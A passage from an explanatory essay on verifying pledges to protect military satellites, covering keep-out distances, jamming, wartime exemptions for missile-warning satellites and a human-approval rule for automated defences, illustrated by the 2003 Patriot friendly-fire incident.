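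A minimum distance between satellites would be the easiest part of the pledge to verify. In geostationary orbit, governments and companies already track satellites closely enough to notice one that parks beside another. Jamming is harder to verify because, although the victim can record the interference and perhaps locate its source, publishing the recording might reveal how sensitive its satellite is. The two sides could exchange such evidence in private. A cyberattack or a corrupted model might leave no evidence, so each side would have to trust the other to keep that part of the pledge.

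The bigger obstacle is that warning satellites also help in conventional war by detecting short-range missiles. An enemy that fires such missiles will not want to give the satellites complete immunity. A pledge limited to peacetime and crises would be easier to accept and would cover the period when a misunderstanding could still start a war.

### Human approval

A rule that a person must approve any attack on a satellite would slow the exchange between the bodyguard and the inspection satellite. It is the hardest of these measures to verify, because inspectors would need access to secret software that its owner could change after they left. A response within a second suggests that no person was involved, but a slower response is only weak evidence that a person was, because software can be programmed to wait ten minutes.

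Human approval can be a formality. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British aircraft for an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A useful rule would therefore also set a minimum time for the decision and require evidence from a second kind of sensor. States could observe each other's exercises to see whether crews follow such a rule, although crews may act differently in a war.

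A country can benefit from adopting the rule alone, without verification, because the rule protects it from acting on its own software's mistakes whatever the other side does. It also slows the country's response to a real attack. That delay is acceptable when a jammed satellite will recover or others can take over its work, but much harder to accept when the satellite is one of a few that warn of nuclear missiles.
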